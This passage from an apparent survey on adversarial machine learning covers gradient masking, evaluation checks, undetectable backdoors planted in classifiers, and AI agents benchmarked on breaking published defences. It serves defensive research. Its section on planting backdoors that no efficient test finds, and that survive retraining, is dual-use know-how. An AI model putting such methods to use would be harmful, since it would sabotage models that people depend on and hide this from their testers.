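A signature's security proof covers every efficient attack, whereas a zero gradient rules out only attacks that follow that gradient. Attackers have got past rounding stages and word searches with other methods, and nobody has shown that fooling such a stage is as hard as solving a problem that cryptographers rely on being hard.

Evading a tree ensemble is NP-complete, but this implies only that some ensembles are probably very hard to evade. Kantchelian and colleagues' solver found evasions for ordinary ones. The result therefore falls short of what cryptography needs, which is problems that are hard in almost every case someone is likely to generate.

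Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones against some classifier, and that it is easy to sample inputs and to check whether a perturbation is within the budget. The search for an adversarial example can then be written as a logical formula to satisfy. If efficient attackers often fail where a solution exists, these formulas are a source of problems that are hard on average. A pipeline with this kind of protection must therefore contain a hard problem, and the presence of a rounding step is no reason to expect one.

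### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The same cryptography limits what testing can establish. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company wants a backdoor, a secret way to change any applicant's result by altering a few details of the application.

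In the first method, the company adds a signature check to the finished classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. Almost no ordinary input contains a valid signature, so the classifier behaves normally. Someone with the secret key can insert a valid signature, which makes the check override the classifier's answer. Without the key, no efficient test can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. A person reading the code might notice the check but still could not trigger it.

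Their second method hides the backdoor even from people who have the model's weights and training data. It works for certain networks with one hidden layer, where training starts from randomly chosen features. The company follows the training procedure exactly but draws the random numbers from a specially designed distribution. Telling this distribution from the normal one would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. This backdoor is easier to copy, because anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can work out the key.

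Suppose a training method always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. A dishonest trainer could use the first method to produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient tester limited to queries could tell it from a robust one. For the networks in the second method, the tester could not tell them apart even with access to the weights. These results concern deliberate sabotage and do not suggest that ordinary training creates such backdoors by accident.

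Retraining may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but has a zero gradient with respect to its weights. Further training by gradient descent then changes nothing, so this form of gradient masking hinders the model's owner instead of an attacker.

Randomized smoothing can help, because its guarantee holds no matter who trained f or why. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a classifier's answers over nearby inputs blocks any backdoor triggered by an input change much smaller than the averaging range. But a trainer who knows that range in advance can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and widening the range enough to block it may make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

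## How to recognise a hidden gradient, and what it costs an attacker

Most pipelines have no certificate of robustness, so engineers have to judge them from attacks that failed. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack failed because its gradient was useless, rather than because the pipeline has no adversarial examples.

### Five warning signs

One sign of a hidden gradient is that a single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one such as PGD. The single-step attack moves the input by the whole budget in the direction of the first gradient, while PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. PGD should therefore do at least as well, and if it doesn't, it has probably got stuck. But poor settings can produce the same result. Five steps of 0.002 cover only a third of a budget of 0.031, so one step of 0.031 may do better even on an ordinary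 network. This sign never appears when the gradient is exactly zero, because neither attack moves the input.

Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks either, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Comparing the two would have exposed the flaw in Boytsov and colleagues' denoiser, which resisted PGD but not a query attack. The comparison would have been less useful for their randomised version, where the query attacks mostly failed. The public leaderboard RobustBench automatically flags a classifier if a query attack does better than the gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues warn that this check can miss flawed evaluations, because query attacks need a lot of computation and find adversarial examples less easily.

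With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. The original attack on Defense-GAN failed this test. The test only works if the attacker can reach some input with a different label, which is not always possible outside image classification. For example, an attacker who can only add content to a malicious program may be unable to make a detector accept it, however much they add.

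Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. In the one-number rounding system, PGD never moves from 0.53, but about 18% of random points within 0.031 of it are adversarial. In high dimensions, however, random guessing usually finds nothing. For a linear classifier that gives equal weight to all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the best perturbation changes the score by √(3 × 3,072) = 96 times the standard deviation of the change from a random perturbation. Even if a tenth of the budget were enough to fool this classifier, 100,000 random guesses would almost certainly all fail.

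Finally, a much larger budget should make an attack much more successful, because it allows every perturbation that the smaller budget allowed and many more. But success can also stay flat because no adversarial example exists within the budgets tested. At 0.51, the rounding system has no adversarial example until the budget reaches 0.04, so tests at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 should all fail. A rising success rate doesn't prove that an attack is good, either, since a poor attack can also improve with a larger budget.

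Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that these signs may miss some cases of masking. They also point out that Mądry and colleagues had already run all five tests on adversarial training, which was one reason to believe that its gradients were useful.

### Checks inside the attack

The warning signs compare the results of finished attacks. Pintor and colleagues devised six automatic checks that look for faults in the attack itself:

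| Check | What triggers it | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by an average of 10% or more | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later input that doesn't work | Return the best input found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss was still improving noticeably over the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
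| Transfer failure | The result fools the surrogate but not the real system | Include every component in the surrogate or the loss |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the perturbation | Change the loss |

The tester first checks about ten inputs for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, because running the full attack would waste time if the gradient were useless. The tester runs the unconstrained attack last, and only if the main attack still fails and no other check explains why. Silent success is a common programming mistake, which Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

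They then used the checks to repair attacks on seven published defences, with 100 test images for each. The table shows each defence's accuracy under each attack. AutoPGD, the gradient attack in AutoAttack, adjusts its own step size. Its column gives the better result from two versions.

| Defence | Original attack | AutoPGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
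| k-winners-take-all, a network with a very noisy loss | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength, a detector | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, a detector | 75% | 2% | 3% |

AutoPGD did about as well as the repaired attack on four defences but much worse on the other three, which have either a noisy loss or a non-differentiable stage. Standard automated attacks are therefore least reliable against defences with these features, which pipelines often have.

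The unconstrained check also triggered on all six published robust classifiers that Pintor and colleagues examined. For five of them, it triggered on two to five images out of ten. They conclude that the robustness figures for these classifiers are unreliable, which seems too strong, because an unconstrained attack getting stuck far outside the budget is weak evidence of how well it works within the budget. A triggered check is still a good reason to try a different loss.

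*Auto-ART* automates this kind of screening, and 92% of the configurations it flagged did have masked gradients, though this figure doesn't show how many masked systems it missed. *Auto-ART* also describes masking in networks with no unusual stage, where one term in an attack's loss can dominate the gradient and push the attack in a poor direction. An attack designed to correct this did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

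### An order of tests for a pipeline

When an attack on a whole pipeline fails, it is hard to tell which stage stopped it, so it makes sense to test each stage alone first. The tester can hold any random choices fixed and compare the software's gradient with finite differences. If the gradient is zero but larger changes to the input alter the output, the stage probably contains a rounding step or something similar. If the gradient and the finite differences disagree at small step sizes, the gradient code may be wrong, as it was for several diffusion purifiers. The check for unavailable gradients would miss that mistake because the incorrect gradient isn't zero.

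Another useful test is to replace a stage's output with the error an attacker would want, as Wong and colleagues did with their constant left turn. If the system still behaves normally, that particular error would not work even with a better gradient.

The tester next builds surrogates for the stages that interrupt the gradient. The tester should check them on attacked inputs, because the camera-chip surrogates looked accurate on ordinary images but failed during attacks. Trying a very simple surrogate can also help, such as the identity function, which worked better than trained surrogates against BaRT.

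A query attack on the complete pipeline then tests the surrogates. If it succeeds within a budget where the surrogate attack fails, the surrogate's gradient is probably misleading. Starting the query attack from the best surrogate result can reduce the number of queries needed, and averaging repeated answers helps if the pipeline is random.

The last test is an attack on the whole system that uses everything learned from the earlier tests. It succeeds only if it changes the system's final behavior, for example by altering a trajectory or getting a malicious program that still runs past every stage. If the attacker can fool individual stages but can't change what the system does, the later stages may really be correcting the errors. This test can be very slow, as it would have been for the malware scanner with an emulator, so a tester might have to use fewer inputs.

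### Obscurity as a cost

If the tests show that a pipeline has adversarial examples and merely hides the gradient, its designers could argue that hiding it is still useful because it makes attacks harder. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019) make a similar argument about defences in general in *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They say that a defence is better than nothing even if an adaptive attacker can weaken it, because it stops simpler attacks and forces the attacker to do more work.

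They tested several defences for a recurrent network that detects malware from the calls a program makes to Windows. Their own defence, sequence squeezing, replaces each group of similar calls with a single representative, which halves the vocabulary from 314 calls to 157. If the replacement changes the network's score by more than 0.18, the system treats the program as malicious. The table shows the share of disguised malware that each defence caught. Without a defence, all three attacks almost always succeeded.

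| Defence | White-box attack that ignores the defence | Black-box attack | Adaptive white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence squeezing | 87% | 49% | 39% |
| Ensemble trained on different parts of the sequence | 86% | 57% | 23% |
| Search for call patterns typical of attacks | 75% | 75% | 12% |
| Adversarial training | 48% | 12% | 11% |

Catching 39% is better than catching almost nothing, so the results support part of the argument. But adapting the attack to sequence squeezing took little extra work. The attacker ran the ordinary attack on both the original and the squeezed sequence up to ten times, for about twenty runs at most. A more persistent attacker might do better.

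The black-box attack beat the ordinary white-box attack on six of the eleven defences and variants tested, which is one of the warning signs of a hidden gradient. The white-box attack may have lost because it used the network's gradient but ignored the defence. Once it took the defence into account, it beat the black-box attack in every case. This explanation is simpler than Rosenberg and colleagues' suggestion that examples that transfer between models are different in kind.

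How much a partial defence helps also depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker who wants to use one particular program may have to spend a long time reworking it, while one with several programs may need only one to get through. If the defence has a 39% chance of catching each program, independently of the others, at least one of three will get through 94% of the time. Rosenberg and colleagues consider the attacker with several programs less realistic.

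Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works, usually a simple one. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also examined about 9,000 samples from July 2022 that a security company's phishing detector could not classify confidently. Most were unlike the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found decades-old tricks.

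A 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector gave similar results. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

This evidence could easily miss gradient attacks. A successful adversarial example may make a detector confidently wrong, so it would not appear among the samples the detector was unsure about, and the victim may never notice or report it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove their claim about real attackers.

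If they are right, though, hiding the gradient is less useful than it seems, because it doesn't hinder attackers who never use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* describes the most practical attacks on network-intrusion detectors as simple changes that require neither queries nor knowledge of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could keep the structure of a gradient attack and replace the gradient with random trials.

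Other kinds of obscurity may hinder these attackers more. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, whose early layers block large-scale attacks such as mass querying. The filter also delays its response, so an attacker can't immediately tell whether an attempt worked. They argue that defences against attackers with limited knowledge are worth having because such attackers are more common. This is a good argument for delays and query limits, but a much weaker one for a rounding step.

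A cost is also not a bound. If adapting an attack costs F once and attacking each input costs c, the average cost of attacking n inputs is

F/n + c

The attacker's one-off effort matters less when it is spread over more images. Sitawarin and colleagues needed 632 queries on average to identify an arbitrary resize, which is about six per image over 100 images. Once someone publishes the method, other attackers can also skip much of the initial work. A certificate, by contrast, holds within its radius however much effort the attacker puts in.

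Researchers also rarely measure the costs that obscurity is supposed to raise. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

### AI agents that break defences

AI agents could reduce the time an expert needs to understand a defence and adapt an attack to it, which may be a large part of the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 came from real research code and 24 from a self-study course with deliberately simple code. An agent could read the defence's code and had to produce adversarial versions of 1,000 images. It succeeded if it reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

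| Attacker | Exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The exercises are versions of real defences from the literature, so the gap suggests that messy code was a large part of the difficulty. In an earlier version of the study, Carlini and colleagues recorded how far the agents got. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, the best model on research code at that point, the agent completed these steps:

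| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence in a form that an attack can use | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Make a single-step gradient attack work | 13 |
| Make an iterative attack work | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures therefore came before the agent tried to compute a gradient. Some defences altered images with complicated code that the agent could not convert. With some randomised defences, the agent had a correct version but rejected it because its outputs did not match exactly.

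The other 20 failures involved the gradient. In nine, the agent could not make the defence differentiable, usually because one component had no obvious differentiable substitute. In another nine, it had a gradient but could not make even a single-step attack work. For one of these defences, it had wrapped the non-differentiable part in a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. In the last two, the single-step attack worked but the iterative one did not.

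No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version did not have. Their failure therefore isn't evidence that these defences are robust. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

There appear to be no published results for 2026 models. The benchmark's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Sonnet 3.7, and *Auto-ART*, from April 2026, still quotes the early figures. The 37% figure is probably well out of date, since many of the failures were ordinary programming problems and coding agents have improved a lot. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did much worse without a library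 of earlier attacks, but attackers of image classifiers have plenty of published methods to give them.

### The same mistake in privacy research

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) found that researchers had overestimated privacy defences in much the same way. In a model inversion attack, an attacker with a face classifier's weights tries to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. The attacker searches for an input z to an image generator G that makes the classifier recognise the output, G(z), as a particular person. The search follows the classifier's gradient, so a defence that disrupts the gradient can make the attack fail without removing the private information.

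Researchers usually tested these defences with a fixed attack. Smith and colleagues changed only the attack's loss and its learning rate, which they raised tenfold. One of their losses sets the target probability for the chosen person to about 1.05 instead of 1. If the classifier gives that person probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to the person's score is roughly p − 1.05. The slope is still about −0.05 when p reaches 1, so the attack can keep improving the face.

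Leakage here is the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier matched to the right person. On one standard set of faces, the improved attacks raised leakage by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, depending on the model. The largest increase, from 10.5% to 69.2%, was for NegLS, a defence that suppresses the gradients the attack uses. For Trap-MID, another recent defence, leakage rose from 40.1% to 87.3%.

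The classifier used to score the faces also affected the results. For one adversarially trained model, the usual scoring classifier matched 43.0% of the reconstructions to the right person, while an adversarially trained classifier matched 90.1% of the same images. A privacy test can therefore underestimate leakage even when the attack has worked.

Smith and colleagues rightly compare this with the history of adversarial examples. Some of the privacy protection may be real, though. The undefended model leaked 96.9% under the improved attacks, so NegLS still reduced leakage, but by far less than the fixed attack had suggested.
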